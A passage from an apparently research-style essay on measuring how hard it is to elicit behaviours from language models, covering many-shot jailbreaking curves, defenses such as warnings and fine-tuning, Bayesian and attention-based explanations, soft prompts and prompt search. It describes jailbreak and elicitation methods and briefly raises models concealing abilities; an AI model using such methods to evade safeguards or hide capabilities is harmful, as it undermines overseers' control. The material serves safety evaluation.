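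Changing the prompt lowered the success rate more than changing the model did. The rate was 61% with 205 demonstrations and no defense. Adding twenty examples of refusals before the prompt lowered it only to 54%, but adding a written warning before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%. (The main text attributes these figures to deception requests and an appendix to requests from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, since the four-category average at 205 demonstrations in the earlier test was 59%.) Anil and colleagues did not measure how often the warning made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless requests, leaving that trade-off to future work. A service that adds such a warning can have a much higher elicitation cost than the same model without it, so testers should record which one they tested.

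### What the fitted curve leaves out

The surprisal of a target reply measures how likely the model is to give that exact reply, not how often it shows the behavior. For yes-or-no questions the two are close, because the target is a single short answer. An average surprisal of 0.1 nats implies that the model gives the answer at least 90% of the time on average. For the harmful requests, as with Clover's insults, the behavior is far more likely than any one wording of it. Because the targets were long texts, their average surprisals were roughly 400 to 560 nats in Anil and colleagues' plots. At 400 nats, a reply has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, yet with 64 demonstrations, between 14% and 37% of Claude 2.0's sampled replies were harmful.

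Surprisal may fall without the model becoming more willing to give a harmful reply. The target replies in these experiments usually came from the same source as the demonstrations, and another language model had written most of them, so each demonstration also shows the model the style and layout of the target. Some of the drop may come from learning, for example, that answers begin with a numbered list. Sampling replies at a few values of n and judging them would show whether harmful replies had become more common.

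K is difficult to estimate from a limited range of demonstration counts. Suppose the target is a one-word answer, and its surprisal after n demonstrations is 10·n^(−0.2) nats in one hypothetical model and 9·n^(−0.246) + 1 in another. From 1 to 256 demonstrations, the curves never differ by more than about 0.2 nats. Ordinary noise could easily hide that difference, so a tester with measurements only in this range has little basis for choosing between them. At a million demonstrations, the first model would give the answer 53% of the time and the second 27%. With still more demonstrations, the first would approach 100%, while the second could never exceed 37%.

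A context window also limits how far anyone needs to extrapolate. The demonstrations of harmful replies took up about 340 tokens each, so a window of a million tokens would hold roughly 3,000 of them, nearly fifteen times as many as the longest prompt Anil and colleagues tried with harmful requests. Extending the power law that far is reasonable but uncertain, because a model may handle text differently at lengths it rarely saw in training. The power law is no basis for predicting what a million demonstrations would do.

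### Later models and attempts to flatten the curve

Later evidence is mixed on whether training can reduce the exponent. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta claimed that fine-tuning its models on examples of safe behavior after unsafe demonstrations effectively neutralized even prompts with 256 demonstrations. But in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the smallest chat model in that family. After 48 demonstrations, their two judges considered only 54% to 56% of its replies to one set of harmful questions appropriate. For insults, the figure was 3% to 4%. Meta may have trained against other kinds of requests, or its result may depend on using a larger model, but "neutralized" seems too strong for the 8B model.

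Ackerman and Panickssery then tried two defenses. One was input sanitization, in which the company running the model removes the official turn markers from user input, so any demonstrations have to use made-up labels. The other was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and long runs of bad demonstrations that end in a good reply. The fine-tuned model replied appropriately at least 96% of the time on all four test sets. The slope also flattened, and on some sets the surprisal of a bad reply rose slightly with more demonstrations. Sanitization alone was enough for the harmful questions, but it left more than half of the replies on the insult set inappropriate.

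This conflicts with Anil and colleagues' finding that training changes only the intercept. Ackerman and Panickssery think that their fine-tuning worked because the training examples included made-up labels as well as official ones, and that without the made-up labels the model did not generalize beyond its training set. They suspect that sanitization flattened the slope partly because such a small model has trouble following unfamiliar labels. If so, sanitization would help less with a larger model.

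The range of lengths offers another explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 65 for insults and 8 to 49 for harmful questions, and tested on at most 48. Their flat curves therefore show that a model can learn to resist demonstrations at about the lengths it was trained on, but not what happens well beyond those lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolate that, for one set of harmful questions, bad replies would start to appear at around 256 demonstrations, which would need four times the context window they used. They note that the slope might also change at lengths they could not test, though Anil and colleagues saw no such change in larger models with hundreds of demonstrations.

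The fine-tuning did not make the model generally worse at learning from examples. It did as well as before on a puzzle that it could solve only by working out the pattern in the prompt. But in long ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23% of the time. This seems to be mainly because of a change in style.

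Research on newer models has focused on defenses rather than on fitting curves. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request substantially lowers success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Anil and colleagues' test, twenty refusals placed before the demonstrations barely helped, so position may matter more than number, although the models also differed. Chen and colleagues also found that, in the two small models, increasing the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16 steadily moved the internal representation of the same harmful request from the region typical of harmful requests toward the region typical of harmless ones.

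The demonstration count may not measure the demonstrated behavior, so this needs to be checked in each model. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that harmless demonstrations, including repeated ones, could also make Llama models comply with harmful requests. If a model needs 200 harmful demonstrations but would also have complied after 200 harmless ones of the same length, the count reflects how the model handles long prompts more than it reflects the behavior. A tester can check this by repeating the measurement with harmless demonstrations as a control.

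For models that reason before they answer, the number of demonstrations needed also depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems, with demonstrations in the prompt meant to elicit a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or one more than the correct result. They varied the length of the demonstrations in tokens and the amount of compute the model spent on reasoning. The attack generally succeeded less often as the model reasoned more, and its success rate often fell toward zero. In some cases the rate rose at first, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to work out what the demonstrations were asking for. A test result for such a model is therefore incomplete unless it includes both the number of demonstrations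 and the reasoning allowance.

None of these studies covers the flagship models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the power law still describes them. Outsiders may find this hard to test because many companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison for this reason, and Chen and colleagues could measure only success rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning also makes the target reply's surprisal harder to define, because the surprisal depends on what the model happened to think first. An outside tester can still count how often the behavior appears at each number of demonstrations, but that count will stay at or near zero early in the curve, where surprisal would have been most useful.

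## Why added demonstrations change a model's behavior

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of a rude writer and a polite one, and each sentence multiplies the odds of the rude writer by the same factor. The many-shot data instead follow a power law, in which each doubling of the number of demonstrations multiplies the surprisal of a bad reply by the same factor. If the mixture is right, the number of demonstrations needed to elicit a bad reply depends partly on how little weight the rude writer had at the start. A power law doesn't require a rude writer, so the number may not reflect any such weight.

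Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. Both give a bad answer a surprisal of 9.9 nats after one demonstration and a probability of 50% after a hundred. In the mixture model, the log-odds of the bad answer are −10 + 0.1n after n demonstrations. In the power-law model, its surprisal is about 9.9·n^(−0.58) nats.

| Demonstrations | Mixture: surprisal (nats) | Mixture: probability | Power law: surprisal (nats) | Power law: probability |
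|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 0.005% | 9.9 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.01% | 2.6 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.00005 | 99.995% | 0.46 | 63% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 100% | 0.18 | 83% |

On log-log axes, the power law's surprisal is a straight line, while the mixture's stays nearly flat and then falls steeply. But both curves are S-shaped when probability is plotted against the logarithm of n, so an S-shaped plot of success rates does not rule out a power law. The curves differ most at the ends, where the probability is very low or close to its maximum.

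Averaging can also hide a sharp transition. Suppose each question in a test starts at a surprisal of 10 nats and follows a mixture that crosses 50% at 10 demonstrations for a third of the questions, at 100 for another third and at 1,000 for the rest. The average surprisal is 6.5 nats after 10 demonstrations, 3.2 after 100 and 0.2 after 1,000. The average declines gradually, although each question's surprisal drops abruptly. Anil and colleagues averaged their surprisals over many questions, so their straight lines may not describe any single question. A tester who has the log-probabilities should plot some questions separately before concluding much from the shape of the average.

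### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

One explanation extends the two-writer mixture to any number of tasks or characters, where the model starts with a prior probability for each and updates it as it reads the demonstrations. Its next answer is an average of what each task or character would produce, weighted by the updated probabilities.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this account into a formula that can be fitted to data. They assume that all demonstrations are equally informative. With one demonstrated task and one group of other tasks, the probability of another example of the demonstrated kind after n demonstrations is

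p(n) = (ρ_d·p_d^(λn+1) + ρ_o·p_o^(λn+1)) / (ρ_d·p_d^(λn) + ρ_o·p_o^(λn)).

Here ρ_d is the prior of the demonstrated task and p_d is the probability that this task gives to such an example. The other tasks have a prior of ρ_o and give the example a probability of p_o. The learning efficiency λ sets how much each demonstration counts, since real examples vary in length and informativeness. (Arora and colleagues call it K, but it has nothing to do with the floor K of the power law.)

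Suppose Clover has a rude task, which has a prior of one in a thousand and produces an insult 80% of the time, and a polite task, which produces an insult 1% of the time. With λ = 0.1, each demonstration multiplies the odds of the rude task by 80^0.1, or about 1.55. The two tasks have equal weight after about 16 demonstrations. After 32, the rude task has more than 99.9% of the weight, and Clover insults the poet about 80% of the time. The rate never exceeds 80%, so the surprisal of an insult never falls below 0.22 nats. A positive K in the many-shot formula could therefore come from an inconsistent character.

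Without demonstrations, Clover insults about 1.1% of poets, but nearly all of these insults come from the polite task and only 0.08 percentage points from the rude one. So the ordinary frequency of a behavior can be a poor guide to the prior of a character that shows it, and a tester has to infer the prior from where the curve turns.

### How well the Bayesian formula fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small transformers they had trained on artificial data from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes with a hidden state that determines the likely next symbol. They sampled equally from all five, so the correct priors were equal. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, and the fitted efficiency generally rose with the length of the examples. This is some evidence that the parameters measure what their names suggest.

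They compared the Bayesian formula with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. They measured error as the root-mean-square error in probability divided by the average observed probability. When they fitted all the data, the four errors were between 0.027 and 0.028. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law.

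The Bayesian formula's advantage depended on a simplification. Arora and colleagues had forced some of the probabilities to be equal across tasks to reduce the number of parameters. Without this restriction, the formula fitted the full curves slightly better but had an extrapolation error of 0.182, the worst of all. Having fewer parameters to overfit may have helped as much as the Bayesian form itself.

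The formulas' errors were even closer together on real models. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. Average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian formula at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but do not claim to have proved it.

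Their error measure also can't settle the conflict at low probabilities. After ten demonstrations, the bad answer has a surprisal of 9.0 nats under one model in the table above and 2.6 nats under the other, but the two probabilities differ by only 7 percentage points. The measure would barely distinguish a formula that predicted a one-in-a-million chance from one that predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance. Someone who cares about rare failures should also compare the fits in surprisal.

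The fitted parameters are more useful for studying what post-training changes. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their models on artificial data from just one of the five processes. A small amount of training greatly reduced the models' priors on the other four but left their knowledge of those processes mostly intact. More training damaged that knowledge too. Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted.

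Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one output over another, changed the probabilities within every task, including the favored task, and made all four formulas fit worse. The claim that post-training only changes priors is therefore too general, even for these small models.

In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned version had lower priors on harmful replies and undesirable personas, but with enough demonstrations the weight of the demonstrated task still approached its maximum. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training mainly moves the intercept. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the priors were estimated by fitting a formula, so they are only as reliable as that formula.

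### Evidence that slows down

The relaxed theorem of Wolf and colleagues is a compromise between the two curves. It lets each demonstration add less evidence than the one before, and the total evidence grows roughly as n^(1−η). The theorem holds even if the gap between the rude and polite writers shrinks towards zero, but it doesn't explain why a model's evidence should grow more slowly with each demonstration.

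Bigelow and colleagues arrive at the same power of n by another route. They assume each answer in the persona's style counts as one error for the alternative, so an ideal Bayesian learner would gain evidence in proportion to the number of demonstrations. They then apply a discount, which they derive by assuming that the surprisal of the nth demonstration follows a power law. Because their model assumes the power law, it cannot explain where the power law comes from. A plausible reason that evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations is that demonstrations overlap, so the hundredth insult adds little information to the first ninety-nine.

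The resulting curve is still not a power law. If the log-odds after n demonstrations are −10 + √n, the surprisal is 6.8 nats after 10 demonstrations, 0.69 after 100 and 0.016 after 200. Until the log-odds reach zero, the surprisal declines more gradually than it would if each demonstration added the same amount of evidence. After that, it falls faster than any power law. Over a limited range, with noisy data, the curve could be hard to distinguish from a power law.

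### Adding demonstrations and steering together

Bigelow and colleagues also used activation steering, which in their theory changes the prior directly. To get the vector that they added to the model's activations, they subtracted the average activations for one kind of answer from the average for the opposite kind. Their formula adds the effects of steering and demonstrations together in log-odds:

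log-odds = L₀ + a·m + g·N^(1−η).

L₀ is the starting log-odds, m the strength of the steering, a its effect per unit, N the number of demonstrations and g the strength of their evidence. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(L₀ + a·m)/g]^(1/(1−η)).

With L₀ = −10, g = 1 and η = 0.5, N* is 100. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers N* to 64 (8²), and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 144 (12²). A small change in steering can therefore have a large effect on a model close to the crossing point but almost none on one far from it.

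The experiment covered 33 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, with 100 random sequences of demonstrations in each case. The correlation between predicted and observed crossing points was 0.97 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern, but needed only a few demonstrations to start matching the persona.

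These correlations are strong, but the tests held out steering strengths and not prompt lengths. They show that the formula can predict the effect of an untried strength from neighboring ones, but not that someone could measure a model with 20 demonstrations and predict what it would do with 500. The additivity also has limits. When the steering was too strong, the answers drifted towards 50% even after very long prompts, and in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

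### Averaging inside an attention head

Anil and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't rely on a prior over characters. It builds on attention heads called induction heads. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and copies information about that token, which is enough to continue a repeated sequence.

Their simplified model generalizes this to demonstrations such as "banana→yellow, grass→green, blood→red, sky→". Early layers gather each demonstration's information at its last token. One attention head then averages these tokens with equal weight. Later layers produce an answer using only this average and the final question.

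As the number of demonstrations n grows, the average depends less on which examples are in the prompt. It settles near a fixed value, and its variance falls as 1/n. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel in their effect on the success rate, but an effect proportional to the variance remains because the later layers respond nonlinearly. The expected success rate is therefore a limit plus a term proportional to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The surprisal has the same form if the limiting probability isn't zero.

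The other mechanism in their appendix involves the special token at the start of every prompt. If this token gets as much attention as ten demonstrations, its share of the total after n demonstrations is 1/(1 + n/10). It has all the attention when there are no demonstrations, half after ten and about 9% after a hundred. As its share falls, the demonstrations have more influence on the model's behavior.

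Arora and colleagues object that the simplified model predicts a power law that levels off only for large n, while formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better. This objection is fair for the averaging of random variation, which Anil and colleagues worked out only for large n. It does not apply to the start token, whose share of attention stays finite without demonstrations and has exactly the form of a bounded power law with an exponent of 1.

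A more serious problem is that both mechanisms predict an exponent of 1, but Anil and colleagues measured larger exponents in larger models. Something else must vary between the models, perhaps the number of heads involved or how they weight the demonstrations. The mechanisms show that ordinary attention could produce a power law, but Anil and colleagues left testing them to future work.

### What the count measures, and how to find out

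On the Bayesian account, the number of demonstrations needed depends on both the prior and the learning speed. As with α and β in the mixture, only the steepness of the curve distinguishes their effects. For Clover, either lowering the rude task's prior from one in a thousand to one in a million or halving λ raises the number needed for equal weight from about 16 to about 32.

A behavior can also need many demonstrations because each one is weak evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, narcissism took more demonstrations to reach its crossing point than the other four personas did, and it responded less to mild steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may have a weaker signal for narcissism, which would explain both results. If so, a tester would be wrong to infer from the high count that the model was unusually far from being narcissistic.

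If the averaging account is right, the count mostly measures learning speed, which depends on how much the demonstrations vary and how quickly they draw attention away from the start token. The starting state still matters, but it need not correspond to a character that the model already had a small probability of adopting. Even a precise count would then be weak evidence about the model's dispositions.

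The accounts also differ on how much protection a developer gains by making bad behavior less likely at the start. Suppose training doubles the starting surprisal from about 10 nats to about 20 and changes nothing else. A model that needed 100 demonstrations to reach a 50% success rate would then need 200 if each demonstration adds the same evidence, 400 if total evidence grows as √n, and about 330 under the power law in the table above.

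Steering against the behavior can help distinguish the accounts. In the Bayesian formula, evidence grows without limit, so enough demonstrations can overcome any fixed amount of opposing steering. An average settles at a fixed value, so if the later layers convert it into log-odds roughly linearly, strong enough steering should suppress the behavior however many demonstrations follow. The table compares log-odds of −10 + √n with log-odds of −10 + 15n/(n + 50). The second expression levels off at 5.

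| Steering against the behavior (change in log-odds) | Demonstrations to reach 50% if evidence keeps growing | Demonstrations to reach 50% if the average levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| −2 | 144 | 200 |
| −4 | 196 | 700 |
| −6 | 256 | never |

The test needs long prompts and token probabilities. A success rate of 99.3% corresponds to log-odds of 5 and one of 99.995% to log-odds of 10, so a curve that looks flat as a percentage may still be climbing in log-odds. If Clover's rude task produces insults only 80% of the time, the log-odds level off in the Bayesian account too. They should then approach the same level regardless of steering, while in the averaging account steering should change that level.

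Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, in the version revised in March 2026, already vary both the number of demonstrations and the strength of steering. Within the range where steering worked normally, long prompts brought the behavior close to its maximum at every strength. This is consistent with evidence that keeps growing as demonstrations are added, but an average with a high enough limit would produce the same result at 128 demonstrations. Stronger steering might reveal the limit, but it also makes the model's answers break down. A better test would use moderate steering and several hundred demonstrations of a behavior that the model is slow to pick up.

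## Searching for the shortest prompt

Demonstrations are not always an efficient kind of prompt. In an experiment from *Why is prompting hard?*, small models learned to imitate players of varying skill who chose between two slot machines. A model played well when its prompt contained a record of expert play, but it won just as much with the best possible prompt, which was a quarter of the length. Clover, too, might need two hundred demonstrations where a few sentences of some other text would work. Elicitation cost can therefore be defined more broadly, as the length of the shortest prompt of any kind that works.

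### Prompt length and Kolmogorov complexity

Cosma defines the prompting complexity of a text as the length of the shortest plausible prompt for it. A plausible prompt is one that a person could read and might have written. The measure is modeled on Kolmogorov complexity, with the prompt as the program and the model as the machine that runs it.

Cosma gives the example of Alice, who turns a few rough notes into a long, polished email with a model's help. The email's prompting complexity is at most the length of the notes plus the instruction to expand them, because the model supplies everything else. A list of fifty random words has no such shortcut, and its shortest prompt probably has to contain the list. (One test for memorized text relies on the same comparison between the length of a passage and the length of its shortest prompt.)

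Cosma's behavioral version measures the length of the shortest plausible prompt that leads to any output meeting a specification. The easiest output to elicit therefore determines the complexity of the whole behavior. Suppose a six-token prompt gets one stock insult out of Clover, and every other insult takes at least forty tokens. The behavioral complexity of insulting the poet is six, although Clover is hardly rude in general. To measure general rudeness, a tester has to require that one prompt work for many poems.

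The complexity can also be zero, when a model shows the behavior without any extra prompt. *Artificiality's First Exam* defines a similar measure and gives the example of a model that continues "1,3,5,7,9" with 11 and 13. Prompt length can't rank two models that both insult poets without any prompting, because the complexity is zero for both.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) recounts Kolmogorov's observation that some languages are optimal, meaning that no string's complexity in them exceeds its complexity in another language by more than a fixed amount. The usual proof puts an interpreter for the other language in front of the program. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the complexity in the optimal language is at most 10,000 bits higher,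 which hardly matters for a string of a billion bits.

Prompting complexity has no such guarantee. A prompt for Clover can't contain Thistle's weights, so a short prompt for Thistle doesn't imply that a slightly longer one will work for Clover. Cosma points out that a text may have a short prompt on one model but need a long one on another, or be unreachable there. Even for one model, the length of the shortest prompt can change with the tokenizer, the chat template or the decoding rule, so a tester has to report all three with the length.

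No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, as Pass notes. Prompting complexity is computable in principle, since only finitely many prompts fit in a context window. Given Yu and colleagues' NP-completeness result, though, testers in practice rely on an incomplete search. That search is much easier if the prompt doesn't have to consist of real tokens.

### Soft prompts and conditional distance

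Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, measures how many optimized input vectors a model needs before it performs a task. Training a soft prompt works as follows:

1. Insert n vectors into the model's input.
2. Run the model on a batch of examples and compute the loss, which is the average surprisal of the desired tokens.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the vectors would change the loss, and adjust the numbers to lower it. The model's weights stay fixed.
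4. Repeat with new examples, for between 512 and 4,096 steps in Nordby's experiments.

Nordby hopes this search will find abilities that people miss when they write prompts by hand, including abilities that a future model might conceal. Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide its workings from gradient descent. That seems too strong, since gradient descent can get stuck on a poor solution, and Nordby acknowledges in a footnote that the result depends on how well the optimizer exploits the model. The search is of little use to attackers because it requires access to the model's weights and input vectors.

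The conditional distance is the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss L for a model M on task data D down to a threshold T:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

When there is no obvious threshold, Nordby uses conditional saturation, the point at which another vector no longer helps by more than a small amount ε:

S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }

(The paper subtracts the two losses in the opposite order, which would make any improvement count as saturation.)

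Most of the experiments used small Pythia models. The table gives losses in nats for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and for the two versions of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict text from the training data | 3.41 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.41 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 13.3 | 6.42 | 2.37 | 1.16 | 0.005 |
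| Predict the token eight places further on | 27.8 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 9.75 |
| Find a path on a grid | 4.00 | 1.15 | 0.761 | 0.678 | 0.638 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| Predict web text, pretrained TinyLlama | 2.310 | 2.342 | 2.292 | 2.286 | 2.285 |
| Predict web text, chat-tuned TinyLlama | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.307 | 2.296 | 2.294 |

The first task is a control. Training had already optimized Pythia to predict this text, so a soft prompt should not help, and it didn't. The 160- and 410-million-parameter models showed no gain either. Nordby suggests that if a prompt did improve a model's predictions here, it might be a sign that the model had been predicting less well than it could.

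Repetition was the clearest success. On average, the model gave each token of the string a probability of about one in 600,000 without vectors and over 99% with 64. The conditional distance depends heavily on the threshold, though. Four vectors are too few and 16 are enough at a threshold of 2 nats, while at 1 nat 16 are too few and 64 are enough.

Saturation is also easy to misjudge. When the 410M model had to repeat a five-token string, the loss was 1.56 with four vectors, 1.40 with 16 and 0.02 with 64. A tester who stopped at 16 because progress had stalled would have missed the drop to near zero. A task can saturate without the behavior ever appearing. On the skipping task, the 410M model's loss was 7.48 with one vector and still 7.10 with 64, which means a probability of about one in 1,200 for the correct token. Nordby suspects the vectors merely pushed the model toward common words.

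In the pathfinding task, the model received an eight-by-eight board with obstacles and had to list the moves from one square to another or report that no path existed. The training paths included wasted and invalid moves, and a small network converted the number of each into the soft prompt's vectors. Nordby calls this a conditional soft prompt. It lets a tester vary the request without writing it as text. In the 160M and 410M models, 16 vectors did better than 64, probably because training stopped too early. Most of the larger models' losses were still falling when training ended, so the data do not show where the task saturates.

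The chess task used move records from online games, with the players' ratings as conditions. The 70M model's loss kept falling until about 512 vectors, where it reached 0.994, and did not improve with 1,024. The best prompted model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the model may have had no real ability at chess, and that the vectors repurposed parts of the model for surface features such as the format of a move. Alternatively, the model may have had some ability that the notation failed to trigger.

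By this point the prompt was a large addition to the model. Each vector had its own network with a hidden layer of 128 units. The 70M model's vectors have 512 numbers each, so 512 such networks contain about 34 million trained parameters, nearly half as many as the model itself. Some of what the prompted model did on the chess task may have come from training those networks.

In the TinyLlama experiment, Nordby tried to undo chat tuning with soft prompts. Web text differs somewhat from TinyLlama's original training data, so the pretrained and chat models each got their own soft prompt, and the fair comparison is at equal prompt lengths. The chat model's loss was 0.025 nats higher than the pretrained model's without soft prompts and 0.009 nats higher when each had 64 prompt vectors, so prompting closed nearly two thirds of the gap. The prompted chat model still slipped into dialogue much more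 often than the pretrained one. Judging by sample outputs, it was also far more willing than the original chat model to go along with questionable requests.

Nordby takes this as support for the view that fine-tuning is often shallow. A related claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that models learn most of their knowledge in pre-training and that post-training merely brings it out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues object in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) that this hypothesis has lacked a precise definition. Nordby's result is weak evidence for either claim because it comes from one small model and relies on loss on web text, which contains too few harmful requests for the loss to reveal much about how the model treats them.

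### Why a vector is not a token

Nordby regards a behavior as natural to a model if a single vector elicits it. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) give a strong reason to doubt this. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, which introduced the cramming test that Meyer and colleagues later used, they used a single vector to get Pythia-160M to reproduce a passage of up to 65 tokens made of randomly chosen words. By Nordby's standard, reciting that passage would be natural to the model.

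The same result makes some of Nordby's counts look too high. Pythia-160M needed more than 16 vectors to bring the loss on the nine-token string below 0.3 nats, although one vector can evidently hold a much longer string. The tasks differ, since Nordby's prompt had to work after any opening text and keep the repetition going, whereas Kuratov and colleagues optimized each vector for a single passage with nothing before it. But Nordby also used the same training settings for every task and says they were not optimal.

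Kuratov and colleagues found that one vector lowered the surprisal of the random words by about 501 bits in Pythia-160M, 630 in Pythia-410M and 1,108 in Pythia-1.4B. A real token from Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 can convey at most 15.6 bits, so matching these reductions would take at least 32, 40 and 71 tokens respectively.

Vector counts are hard to compare between models of different sizes. Larger models generally need fewer vectors, and Nordby suggests that the abilities in question take less specifying in a larger model. But each vector in a larger model can convey more information, so the count could fall even if the behavior were no more accessible. A tester could allow for this by first measuring how many bits one vector carries in each model.

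A soft prompt may also have no counterpart in text. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes one that makes a model concise. The real tokens closest to its vectors include "London" and foreign words meaning "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". Their cosine similarity to the vectors was around 0.09, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction in a space of 2,000 dimensions would have about as close a match among 100,000 random token vectors. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, likewise warn that matching vectors to the vocabulary can give arbitrary or contradictory text, even when the soft prompt works well.

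Even a vector that reproduces a text exactly does not affect the model as the text would. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimized vectors to reproduce passages, then placed each vector in the prompt before the passage it encoded. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell, and they failed almost completely when they had to generate their answers. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that such a vector can steer a model to the right output without giving it information it can use in other ways.

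Every prompt of k real tokens is also a soft prompt of k vectors, so the true minimum number of vectors can't exceed the true minimum number of tokens. The minimum number of vectors would be a useful lower bound on the token count if anyone could find it. But a search only gives an upper bound on that minimum, and an upper bound on the smaller quantity does not bound the larger one. If Clover insults poets after eight optimized vectors, the shortest text with the same effect could be three tokens long or three thousand, or there may be no such text.

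### Searching over real tokens

Tokens are discrete, so a searcher can't adjust a prompt gradually. Gradients can help identify promising replacements, but the searcher still has to test each one, and a change that helps on its own may be useless after the next change. Researchers can be sure of finding the best prompt only when there are few enough candidates to try them all. *Why is prompting hard?* makes this possible by using models that predict binary sequences and limiting prompts to 15 digits in its main experiments.

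In one case, every training sequence came from one of two biased coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The task was to make the model predict flips of the 70% coin. The best prompt is an unbroken run of heads, even though the coin rarely produces one. Ten heads in a row raise the odds of the 70% coin to about 276,000 to 1, whereas a typical sequence from that coin, such as seven heads and three tails, raises them to about 340 to 1.

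The best prompt for a behavior may be a poor example of it. Suppose Clover had learned only two characters, one polite and one occasionally sarcastic. The shortest prompt for occasional sarcasm might then consist entirely of sarcastic remarks. Someone who didn't know which characters Clover had learned could easily misread that prompt as evidence of a more extreme disposition. Testers usually don't know what a real model's pre-training data contain, so they should be cautious about interpreting the wording of an optimized prompt.

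The wording a search finds can also depend on chance. In a test with real language models and film reviews, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many candidate prompts for eliciting positive or negative reviews. When they scored the candidates on 250 reviews, they seldom identified the best one, and they needed about 1,700 reviews for an even chance of doing so. They note that prompt searches typically use batches of about 200 examples. For the small models, the best prompt was often hard to identify because many were almost equally good. This matters less for measuring elicitation cost, which requires only a short prompt that works, but two almost equally good prompts can have quite different lengths.

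Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain why unrestricted searches so often return gibberish prompts, which they call pseudoprompts. A typical search looks for the question q that minimizes −log P(a | q), the surprisal of the wanted answer a. Nothing in this formula favors language over gibberish, and there are far more gibberish strings than sentences. Like Li and colleagues, Nando Tezoh and colleagues therefore penalize improbable prompts. They minimize

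−log P(a | q) − log P(q),

which adds the surprisal of the question itself. By this measure, ten predictable tokens at 3 bits each (30 bits) cost less than three strange ones at 17 bits each (51 bits).

They tested the idea on 371 trivia questions with the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. An unrestricted search found ten-token prompts that often gave the answer a higher probability than the original question did, but the prompts were gibberish. Adding the second term did not make them readable when the search started from random tokens. The prompts were much more readable when the search started from a question written by a second model, which they had trained to generate questions from answers.

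Nando Tezoh and colleagues' method also starts from such a question, then makes small random edits and uses the combined formula to accept or reject each one. A language model judged the method's prompts the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. These prompts gave the answer a slightly lower probability than the original questions did, and some missed the target. The method replaced a question about the two sides in the First World War with "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", for which the listed answer is France.

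A tester should report the shortest prompt found both with and without a readability requirement. Ordinary users of a poetry website will never type an unreadable pseudoprompt by accident, but someone with access to the weights and a search program could find one.

### Signs that the measured cost is wrong

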